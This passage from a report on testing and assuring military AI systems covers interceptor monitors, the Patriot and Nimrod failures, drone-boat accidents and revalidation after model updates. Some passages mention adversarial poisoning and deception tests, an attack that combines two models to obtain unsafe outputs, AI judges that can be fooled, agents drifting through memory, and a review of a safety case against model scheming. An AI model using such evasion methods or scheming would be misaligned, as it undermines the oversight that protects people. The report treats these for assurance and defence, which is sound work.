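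A rule to hold fire whenever visibility is poor and the object has no transponder signal would be much cheaper, and would cut the expected rate of wrongful engagements to one every 400 years. But attacking drones do not broadcast their identity either, so the rule would leave the base without its interceptor in poor visibility.

### When holding fire is also dangerous

An F-16 can pull up, but an interceptor facing an unidentified object may have no safe fallback, because either choice could kill people. If p is the probability that the object is a crewed aircraft, then holding fire costs fewer lives on average when:

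p × deaths if it hits an aircraft > (1 − p) × deaths if a drone gets through

Suppose an average of three people die if the interceptor hits an aircraft, and one dies if a drone gets through. In the conditions above, the classifier and monitor would allow about five shots a year at crewed aircraft. If only two drones a year arrive in such weather, firing every time would kill about 15 people a year to save two, so the interceptor should hold fire.

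Now suppose 40 drones attack on one foggy night, while five aircraft pass with their transponders off. The classifier and monitor would have about a 1 in 8 chance of wrongly approving a shot at one of those aircraft, which works out to 0.4 expected deaths. Holding fire could lead to 40 deaths, so it is no longer the best fallback, even though the classifier and monitor are no better than before.

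Counting lives gives a strong argument against a single permanent fallback, but it does not settle the matter, because the law protects civilians in ways that an average does not reflect. Officials should decide in advance what the interceptor does in peacetime and under attack, and who may change the setting. An enemy might send a few cheap drones to make the base switch to the more dangerous setting while an airliner is approaching, so the change should trigger a warning to air traffic control.

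The team can also look for actions that delay the choice. The interceptor could launch early and keep its warhead disarmed while a second sensor examines the object, if the interceptor can still turn away in time. The base could first try jamming the object's control link, or send people to shelters to make waiting less dangerous. Each option needs its own time limit. If identifying the object takes another six seconds and it will arrive in five, the monitor has to use the fallback that officials chose beforehand.

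## Try the whole system in the field with its operators

By the time the hypothetical base-defence interceptor reaches a test range, its team has measured the classifier and the monitor, usually separately, and may have proved some properties of the launcher's software. In field trials, these parts have to work together for the first time, in real weather, with unreliable radio links and a crew that has other duties.

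### From the bench to the range

Engineers start with integration tests, which connect the real computers, sensors and displays and feed them recorded or simulated signals. This exposes timing and communication faults that tests of single components would miss. Suppose the invented interceptor can still turn away from an aircraft up to eight seconds after the classifier labels it a drone. The monitor takes one second, the display one second and the operator four, so a veto should arrive with two seconds to spare. But with 30 objects on the screen, the display takes four seconds to update and the veto arrives a second too late, even though every part met its own requirement in tests with one object.

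In developmental trials, builders and government testers take the system to a range and test it against target drones. They may find that the launcher shakes the camera, or that smoke from one launch hides the next target. For situations too dangerous to arrange, they can combine live equipment with people in simulators and computer-generated aircraft, a method called live, virtual and constructive testing. A crew might see a real drone and a simulated airliner on the same screen, and testers could learn whether the crew would have fired on the airliner.

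Operational testers then hand the system to ordinary soldiers while opponents try to get past its defences. They may discover that crews switch off an alarm because it sounds too often, or approve every launch once 20 drones are approaching. American programmes usually run these tests on early production models, when changes are expensive. Some Navy ships are tested so late that, GAO warns, sailors may first learn what a new vessel can and cannot do during exercises or its first deployment.

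### What testers have to measure and record

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational tests and treats the operator as part of the system. Testers must evaluate how often the system does its assigned tasks, how often it does unintended ones, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle. They must also assess whether users can predict what it will do, even outside its expected limits, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

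The manual also requires live-fire tests to include attempts to poison the system's data, deceive it, and extract information from it, as an enemy might. Testers keep a separate set of test data that developers never see, which includes some erroneous inputs and unfamiliar conditions. Testers must also plan for safety on the range and document unexpected behaviour.

But the manual sets no pass marks, so each project still has to decide how much confusion or delay is too much. It also excludes reinforcement learning until test methods mature, so it covers the interceptor's classifier but not an agent like Centaur. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic tests of any autonomous weapon, but testers of reinforcement-learning agents have less guidance on how to run them.

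The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) partly fills this gap. It offers advice, not policy, for military systems that act independently in the physical world, whether they use machine learning or hand-written rules. Its recommended methods include adversarial testing, run-time assurance and surrogate platforms (substitute vehicles that carry the software under test). It also acknowledges that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet mature.

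Another of its methods, cognitive instrumentation, records what happens inside the software as well as what the vehicle does. If the interceptor swerves towards a helicopter, a position log will show the swerve but not its cause. The team also needs the classifier's scores, the monitor's decisions, the picture on the operator's screen and the time of every command. All the recorders need a common clock. If two of them differ by a second, the team may not be able to tell whether a veto came before or after the launch.

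### Measure how much operators rely on the machine

Operators over-rely on a machine when they accept its wrong recommendations, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. Testers can measure both by inserting known mistakes. Suppose two crews each receive 200 launch recommendations from the invented interceptor, 20 of which are for crewed aircraft:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
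| Drones it allowed the interceptor to engage, out of 180 | 120 | 178 |
| Crewed aircraft it protected with a veto, out of 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 139 | 186 |

Crew B makes many more correct decisions but allows shots at 12 crewed aircraft. Crew A just meets the project's limit of 1 missed veto in 20 but lets a third of the drones through. An overall score would rank Crew B higher even though it is more dangerous. Crew B probably needs practice with a machine that makes mistakes, while Crew A may need a better display or a good reason to trust the classifier.

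Both results probably overstate how reliably crews veto wrong recommendations, because one recommendation in ten was wrong and the crews had reason to stay alert. If the safeguards met their budget, a real crew would face a wrongful engagement about once in five years, and people who see errors that rarely tend to stop looking for them. A more realistic trial would put crews on full, mostly quiet shifts and insert a mistake without warning. At one mistake per shift, the 59 successful vetoes needed to support the 1-in-20 limit would take 59 shifts. The team should spread these shifts over many crews, since decisions by the same crew tend to be similar.

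*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, warns against depending on questionnaires, although they are much cheaper. Operators who are new to a system may not know what they have failed to understand. Testers can instead pause a simulation, blank the screen and ask operators where the friendly aircraft are and what the machine will do next. To measure workload, they can give operators a simple second task and note when they start to neglect it.

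### How Patriot shot down two allied aircraft

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a well-documented example of a crew and an automated weapon failing together. Patriot classified objects with programmed rules rather than a learned component, but its crews had much the same job as the interceptor's operator.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

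The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory factors. The classification rules were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification mode, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

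Some of these parts had passed their own checks. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted identification before the engines started, and the battery's equipment for encrypted identification was working when its crew fired.

The crew could have waited, and the British board of inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board said the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. A designer would want to know which is right, since a minute is long enough to call another unit and ten seconds probably isn't.

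US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are more useful to engineers, because transponders sometimes fail and one failure should not be enough to get an aircraft shot down.

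On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile, and soldiers violated launch procedures. The published summary of the investigation did not explain why the batteries made the mistake.

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the threat its crews had trained for. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. An Army briefing quoted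 in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that, after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Testers would have learned more from a few dozen flights designed to cause trouble than from flying a lot of friendly aircraft past a battery. In these flights, aircraft would have descended towards a base with their transponders off while an isolated crew expected a missile attack. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, so a trial with 1,000 typical flights would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of producing one. A separate test with the aircraft's power supply disconnected could have revealed that the cockpit gave no warning.

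Exercises had already shown that the encrypted identification system performed badly, and Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had found that Patriot misclassified objects. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption. After the war, the Army tested new software meant to correct the faults, but friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still too common in the trial. Its evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough to use the software. The request to release the software mostly did not address these problems.

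Friendly fire is still a problem for modern air defences. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, partly for systemic reasons, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

People can over-rely on decision-support tools too. In 2026 an American strike during the war with Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Palantir's Maven system, which helps people choose targets. Newsweek reported in November that officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether better trials with operators would have prevented the strike.

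### Accidents with the US Navy's drone boats

Trials of the US Navy's autonomous boats went wrong in three successive months of 2025. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that in May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped because they had not followed their instructions. Personnel worked through the night to tow them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*.

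In June, a support boat was towing an autonomous craft made by BlackSea Technologies when the craft suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The testers had not meant to enable the autonomy software until the boats were well out to sea, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

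In July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from different makers, BlackSea and Saronic.

Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, attributes the June and July accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software. This explanation comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but did not publicly explain why.

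If that explanation is right, cheaper tests could have found some of the faults. On a bench, engineers can cut the link between the autonomy software and the engine controls, restart either one, or send a command while the engine controls are in neutral. They can also give the engine a physical cut-off that software cannot override, and require crews to use it before anyone attaches a tow rope. Testing for the July collision would also have required one boat to stop unexpectedly in front of another, which a maker testing only its own boat might never try.

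The Navy kept developing the BlackSea craft. It confirmed the type's first live-fire training exercise in July 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

### Whether uncrewed vehicles need different safety rules

A few months before these accidents, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that the Department of Defense broaden its test-safety policies, because uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. CNAS expects this to make testing more efficient. A follow-up from CNAS (2025) examines interactions between autonomous systems in the same environment, which would include a collision between two drone boats.

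The argument is sound for the vehicle. A test pilot's life depends on the aircraft, so testers have to approach its limits cautiously. With a cheap uncrewed interceptor, they can test those limits early and even crash a few on purpose to see what the software does.

But people are often near an uncrewed vehicle. The captain in the June accident was in another boat, and the test at sea had not begun. In August 2025 an interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, The Daily Upside reports. Removing the operator also moves responsibility for safety to the designers, developers and testers, according to the Pentagon's guidebook.

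The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) helps American range commanders decide whether an experimental aircraft is safe to fly. Testers can make that decision easier by relying on the aircraft's physical limits instead of its software. If the invented interceptor cannot exceed 80 metres per second and its battery lasts 90 seconds, it cannot travel more than 7.2 kilometres in still air, whatever its neural network does. If the area within that distance, plus an allowance for wind, is empty, the team could accept a high chance of losing the interceptor. It should not relax the rules for people who load, tow or recover one.

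### Fast trials and independent tests

Late testing finds faults when they are hardest to fix, which is the best argument for faster trials. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that 79 major American weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. GAO wants programmes to involve testers from the beginning, test in short cycles, ask users for feedback throughout, and give testers access to detailed digital models of the weapon. It found that policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices, and it found no evidence of them in the plans of the eight programmes it examined. The Defense Department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

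Anduril, a manufacturer, makes a similar case. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes a trial of the company's Altius drone. Anduril paused the trial after checks elsewhere revealed a software fault that could make the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the fault and the drone flew two days later, which is a good example of what quick trials can do. Anduril also argues that the reported failures are a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. This defence is weaker, because a company can run thousands of easy tests, and the number of failures does not indicate how many could have killed someone.

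Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, fears that competition with China will displace testing. He warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that forces will then discover on the battlefield that their systems do not work as intended. Builders also have reasons to interpret bad results favourably. Officials dismissed Patriot's problems with operators as training issues to be fixed later, but most were never fixed.

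GAO proposes involving testers earlier, which is compatible with their independence. A November 2025 memorandum from the defence secretary orders faster and more adaptable testing but also less test oversight. GAO finished its draft before the memorandum appeared and did not assess it. The operational test office is already being cut, so there is a real danger that programmes will speed up testing without the early involvement of testers that is supposed to make faster testing safe.

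The interceptor's builders should fly it as often as they can, with soldiers at the controls from the first months, and tell the government's testers about failures as they happen. But for the test that informs the decision to field it, the testers should freeze one version, choose the crews and scenarios themselves, and keep the scenarios secret until the day of the test. They should send their report directly to the official who accepts the risk. After 2003, the Army tested Patriot's new software with operators and the trial revealed the problems, but that was of little use if the people deciding whether to release it read only the project's own account.

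## Keep the evidence valid after fielding

Testers freeze one version of a weapon for the trial that informs the fielding decision, but the weapon keeps changing after it is fielded. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware over decades, while the software and AI models on it have to change within days or hours. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives the example of a model that developers update overnight for the next day's mission. After such an update, the earlier test report covers a model that is no longer in use.

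Evidence can also become invalid when the weapon hasn't changed. A new theatre brings different aircraft, weather and backgrounds, and an enemy who keeps losing drones will build a different kind. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. Repeating every test after every change would take too long, so the project team has to know which tests to repeat.

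### Trace each change to the claims it affects

The team should keep a register that links every claim in the safety case to its evidence. For each piece of evidence, the register should state which weights, sensor, site and threat it covers. When something changes, the team can look up what has expired. For the hypothetical base-defence interceptor, part of the register might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that survives |
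|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the classifier | Classifier tests; the monitor's miss rate; operator trials based on the old network's mistakes | Proof that a veto blocks a launch; flight limits |
| Engineers replace the camera | All of the above; timing tests | Proof that a veto blocks a launch, if the launcher's software is the same |
| The base opens to civilian flights | Traffic figures; hazard analysis; legal review | Error rates for aircraft and conditions already tested |
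| The enemy's drones change shape | Drone detection rates; results of simulated attacks | Error rates on crewed aircraft |

A retrained classifier makes different mistakes, and the monitor may catch fewer of them. The monitor's miss rate of 1 in 100 may therefore be out of date even though the monitor hasn't changed, which is easy to overlook.

CSIS proposes that Britain give routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions, a faster route to approval than material changes, such as a new network design or operating environment. That is sensible, but the team cannot tell from the kind of change alone how much the risk has changed, so it should treat the label "routine" as provisional until the test results are in.

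### Compare the new network with the old one

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on a new version to check whether anything that used to work no longer does. Retraining changes some results on purpose, so the team has to decide beforehand which changes it will tolerate.

Suppose the enemy starts flying drones with fabric wings, and the interceptor misses too many of them. The developers add pictures of the new drones and retrain. They then run both networks on the same 70,000 invented tracks, 10,000 of each type:

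| Type of track | Mistakes by old network | Mistakes by new network |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 3 | 0 |
| Light aircraft | 4 | 1 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 1 |
| Gliders | 3 | 1 |
| Military jets | 4 | 1 |
| Microlights | 4 | 12 |
| **All crewed aircraft** | **22** | **16** |
| Drones | 900 | 400 |

The new network mistakes three times as many microlights for drones as the old one, presumably because microlights have fabric wings too. With 10,000 tracks, a type can have at most four mistakes and still support the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the new network fails. A team would still release it if they looked only at overall accuracy, which rises from 98.7 to 99.4 per cent, and total mistakes on crewed aircraft, which fall.

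The team can also check whether bad luck explains the difference. Suppose the new network corrects three of the old microlight mistakes and adds 11. If retraining had made microlights neither easier nor harder to recognise, each of these 14 changed results would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least 11 would get worse is:

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384, or about 3 per cent

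That is fairly strong evidence of a real decline, but it is weaker than it looks because the team compared six types of aircraft, and any of them could have done badly by chance.

Only about 400 microlights a year pass the base, so most of the 10,000 tracks would have to come from test flights, other bases or simulation. The final test still needs its own sealed tracks, because developers will reuse the regression set.

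### Set limits on performance in service

After fielding, the team can keep comparing the classifier's labels with transponder signals and flight records, whether or not the weapon is armed. If the classifier makes mistakes at the permitted rate, the team should find about 20 a year, or 1.7 a month.

A limit of six mistakes in a month would raise a false alarm only about once in 11 years, if mistakes occur independently. It would usually catch a fivefold increase in the error rate in the first month, but would take about eight months on average to catch a doubling. By pooling the counts from 50 bases, the team could usually detect a doubling within a week or so, if it affected all of them.

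Each limit needs an action attached to it. At six mistakes, for example, the base might require an operator to approve every launch. If the errors continue, it might disarm the interceptor and go back to guns. The number of drones that get through needs a limit too, because an enemy's new design will show up in that count first. The team has to arrange all this before fielding, which at least three of the ten American projects in GAO's survey had apparently not done.

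### Decide beforehand who can act

British policy requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and fresh assurance whenever a team modifies a model. CSIS finds that neither duty has yet become a concrete contract term. It recommends that contracts list the events that prompt a decision on retraining, such as falling performance or incident reports, and name the person who decides. A Responsible AI Senior Officer would decide on routine retraining and pass material changes up the approval chain. CSIS also wants dedicated money for monitoring and retraining, since suppliers have little reason to do this work unpaid for years.

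Restricting a weapon in wartime should be much easier than relaxing a restriction. The operator or the base commander should be able to disarm the interceptor at once, without asking anyone. The senior officer could release a retrained network overnight if it passed every limit. Running 70,000 tracks of 200 pictures each takes about four hours on a computer that processes 1,000 pictures a second. A network that fails a limit should go to the duty holder.

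In the case of the fabric-winged drones, that official would have to choose between the old network, which misses 9 per cent of drones, and the new one, which endangers microlight pilots. The duty holder might approve the new network for two weeks, on condition that the authorities close the nearby airspace to microlights. The time limit matters because emergency permissions tend to outlast the emergency.

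Some of this preparation has begun. The European Defence Agency recommends testing each new model in controlled conditions, then introducing it gradually into live missions. For military aircraft, slides from the European Defence Agency (2025) describe three sets of exceptions to the normal rules in a crisis, graded basic, important and crucial. They also call for airworthiness authorities to coordinate closely with operational commands. Weapons with learned components need a similar list of exceptions, written before a war starts.

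### Let a computer recheck parts of the safety case

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose automating some of the work of revising a safety case. They call this continuous assurance. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it at a critical level.

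Engineers model the robot mathematically and list the properties it should have. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list, a program reruns the checks and redraws the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with one claim for each property and the latest result beneath it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also plan to keep the argument current while the robot is working. Each claim would carry machine-readable labels recording details such as which monitor checks its assumptions, the minimum acceptable confidence and the cost of replacing the evidence. If a monitor detected a broken assumption, the software would reopen the claim. After an update, the software would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would start with those cheapest to recheck or most important for safety.

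So far, they have built only the part that works before deployment, and engineers still add the labels by hand. Learned components are left for future work. The program also cannot judge whether a result is good enough. For example, the checker can calculate the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, but someone still has to decide what probability is acceptable.

After each release, the interceptor's team could already have a computer confirm that the weapon contains the tested weights, repeat the proof about the operator's veto and compare every type of aircraft with its limit. The computer could not establish that the test tracks still resemble the traffic over the base. An automatically updated diagram may make an old assumption look current, so each assumption should show the date a person last checked it.

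### When lawyers need to look again

Most rules on repeating a legal weapon review depend on whether the weapon has changed. Britain repeats the review after any change in a system's use or capability, and Australia does so for modified weapons. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, argues that new knowledge about an unchanged weapon can matter just as much.

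In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a pattern on traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, makes the software misidentify them. Testers had included typical local clothing but had not found this fault. Neither the drones nor their surroundings have changed, so a rule that requires a new review only after a change would not apply. Belgium's procedure comes closer to what Kwik wants because it calls for re-evaluation when relevant information appears after a review.

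Kwik proposes that lawyers treat every approval as provisional, continue the review after fielding, collect data from operations and revise their conclusions promptly. Kwik recommends this as good practice and does not claim that existing law requires it. It would also require substantial resources, because someone has to investigate how strikes affect civilians, which armed forces often do badly.

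Even a prompt legal review would probably take longer than the month in which the imagined deaths occur, so commanders have to act before it finishes. They could ground the drones, or use them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby. Checking only for distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because at that stage commanders would know only that the victims were local people. Commanders also need to see one another's reports, because a platoon that reports a single death may take it for a freak accident and miss the pattern that ten reports together would reveal.

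For the interceptor, a new legal review makes sense if a change takes it outside the conditions the lawyers approved, adds a new kind of target or worsens an error rate they relied on. It also makes sense if field data show that the original error rate was wrong. Kwik thinks the fear that new weights automatically invalidate a review is overstated, and that seems right for an update that stays within every limit. The network that mistakes microlights for drones should get a new review.

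### Agents that change without a new version

The interceptor's weights stay fixed between releases, so the team at least knows when its classifier has changed. A team can't count on knowing this about an AI agent, which combines a general-purpose model with memory, software tools and a program that lets the model take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

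Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods can support such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They conclude that agents weaken all eight, which fall into four groups:

| What testers assume | Why agents are different | What the researchers propose |
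|---|---|---|
| They can specify the behaviour in advance | An agent chooses its own sources and tools, and can reach a good answer by unacceptable steps | A narrow role; checks on every step; rules that block forbidden actions |
| The behaviour is stable | Memory accumulates, goals can shift, and identical inputs can produce different plans | Repeated runs to measure normal variation; recorded runs that testers can replay; comparison with a frozen copy |
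| Parts that work separately will work together | Agents act on one another's unpredictable outputs | Tests of the whole group; deliberate faults at handovers; renewed approval when an agent joins |
| A person can supervise | Recommendations may arrive faster than anyone can examine them | Not assessed |

Combining agents can make unsafe results more likely. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time.

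Memory is the biggest obstacle to keeping evidence valid after fielding. In one of the report's scenarios, an agent tracks ships and passes information about them from one watch officer to the next, including its own guesses, which it doesn't mark as guesses. The agent's behaviour gradually changes, but its software version does not, so the usual procedure doesn't trigger a new test. Wiping the agent's memory would restore the tested behaviour, but it would also erase the information the agent is meant to carry between watches.

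The frozen copy is probably the most useful of the proposals. Testers keep a copy of the agent as it was when they approved it and give it a sample of the inputs that the working agent receives. If two fresh copies of an agent normally disagree on 4 per cent of inputs, testers would expect about eight disagreements in a sample of 200. If the working agent and the frozen copy disagree on 24, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

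Testers then have to find out whether the working agent has learned something true about the ships or is repeating an old mistake. They can replay the run with one memory removed at a time to look for the one that caused the change. A large enough change would trigger a new approval, and any uncertainty that testers could not resolve would get an expiry condition and a named owner.

Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new approval. Richard and colleagues worked from public documents and about a dozen interviews and ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may be further ahead. Many of the methods they recommend are unproven in military use. Some use another AI model to judge the agent's work, but such judges can be fooled, so the researchers prefer them for finding suspicious cases rather than for certification. The missing assessment of human supervision is a serious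 gap, because the main safety claim for these systems is often that a human decides.

### New models within 30 days

American policy will make these changes more frequent. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, directs its AI office to arrange for forces to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release. The strategy makes this a primary criterion for buying models, and lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. The department will track how fast its main AI projects deploy. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that these measures will become benchmarks for programmes across the department.

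Updating quickly can help because a newer model may make fewer mistakes, and an old one may have weaknesses that enemies have had months to study. The target concerns large general-purpose models, so it does not require anyone to replace the interceptor's classifier every month.

For an agent, however, a new model invalidates most of the evidence at once. The measured variation between runs no longer applies, and the frozen copy contains the old model. If full tests took 90 days and a supplier released a model every 60 days, forces that always used the latest one would never have a fully tested agent. The strategy sets measures for speed, use and effect on the mission, but none for how much of the test evidence is still current.

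The 30-day target is workable for drafting documents, where a person has time to catch errors. For targeting and battle management, the department could spend the 30 days running the new model beside the old one on live data, without showing commanders the new model's recommendations. It should switch only when the new model has passed the tests for that role. Rules enforced by separate software, such as a block on sending any strike order without a named officer's approval, would need only a short retest because they do not depend on the model. Contracts should also guarantee notice before a supplier withdraws or alters a model, as CSIS recommends for Britain, so that the supplier's schedule does not force the department to use an untested model.

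## Judge whether a safety case should be believed

A project can keep every test result in its safety case up to date and still reach the wrong conclusion. Before a duty holder accepts the remaining risk, someone who did not write the case should try to find out whether it is wrong. That assessor can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Is the claim the right one?
2. Does the argument hold if the evidence is true?
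3. Is the evidence what the team says it is?
4. What would defeat the case?
5. Who gains if officials accept it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because there is little point in checking test data that support the wrong claim. In Britain's best-known failure of a military safety case, the people responsible for checking it asked almost none of these questions.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

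On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in a bay with no fire suppression. The duct dated from about 1969, and later modifications had made the danger worse.

The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to find dangers of this kind. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), from the inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, explained why it had not. According to the executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems did the first two phases of the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004,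 BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The defence ministry's Nimrod team did the third phase, with a fairly junior person in charge. It did not read BAE's reports carefully, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

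The fault was easy to understand. Fuel could leak near a very hot pipe, and a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. But those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry was also reorganising and cutting costs. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's criticism that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". One such question was how many hazards were still open, and asking it required no knowledge of fuel systems.

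BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt about the source of the fuel is reasonable, because most of the wreckage disappeared. But the criticism of the safety case holds whatever the source was, because BAE had left the duct hazard open.

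Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to discourage people from assuming safety. The armed services or their regulator would write and maintain them instead of industry, and the people who fly and repair the aircraft would have a major role. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case and one risk register. Haddon-Cave also called for an independent airworthiness authority, and Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

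Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough by itself, since the ministry's own team rated H73 tolerable. Doing the work in-house is also harder for a learned component, because the supplier usually holds the training data and knows which versions failed. For the hypothetical base-defence interceptor, the armed service should own the argument and the list of hazards, and the supplier should provide evidence that the service can check.

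### Check the claim

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) provides a good civilian example of how to begin judging a safety case. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

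The reviewers had trouble with the claim before they reached any evidence. The developers had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident. The claim covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the software tools and memory that people might connect to it, or whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment.

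An assessor should also question the claim that the invented interceptor wrongly engages no more than one crewed aircraft in 100 years. Does a hot-air balloon count as a crewed aircraft, and does a launch that the operator aborts count as an engagement? The claim also omits people on the ground, so debris from a successful interception can fall on a village and kill civilians without breaking any limit in the case.

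### Check the reasoning before the evidence

To check the reasoning, the assessor assumes that all the evidence is true and looks for a way the conclusion could still be false. For example, a system may be unsafe even if the team has dealt with every hazard on its list, because the list may be incomplete. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, 2020) calls for each step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if everything supporting it is true. The team would therefore have to add a claim that the list is complete, and support it. Nobody can prove such a claim, but writing it down lets an assessor challenge it.

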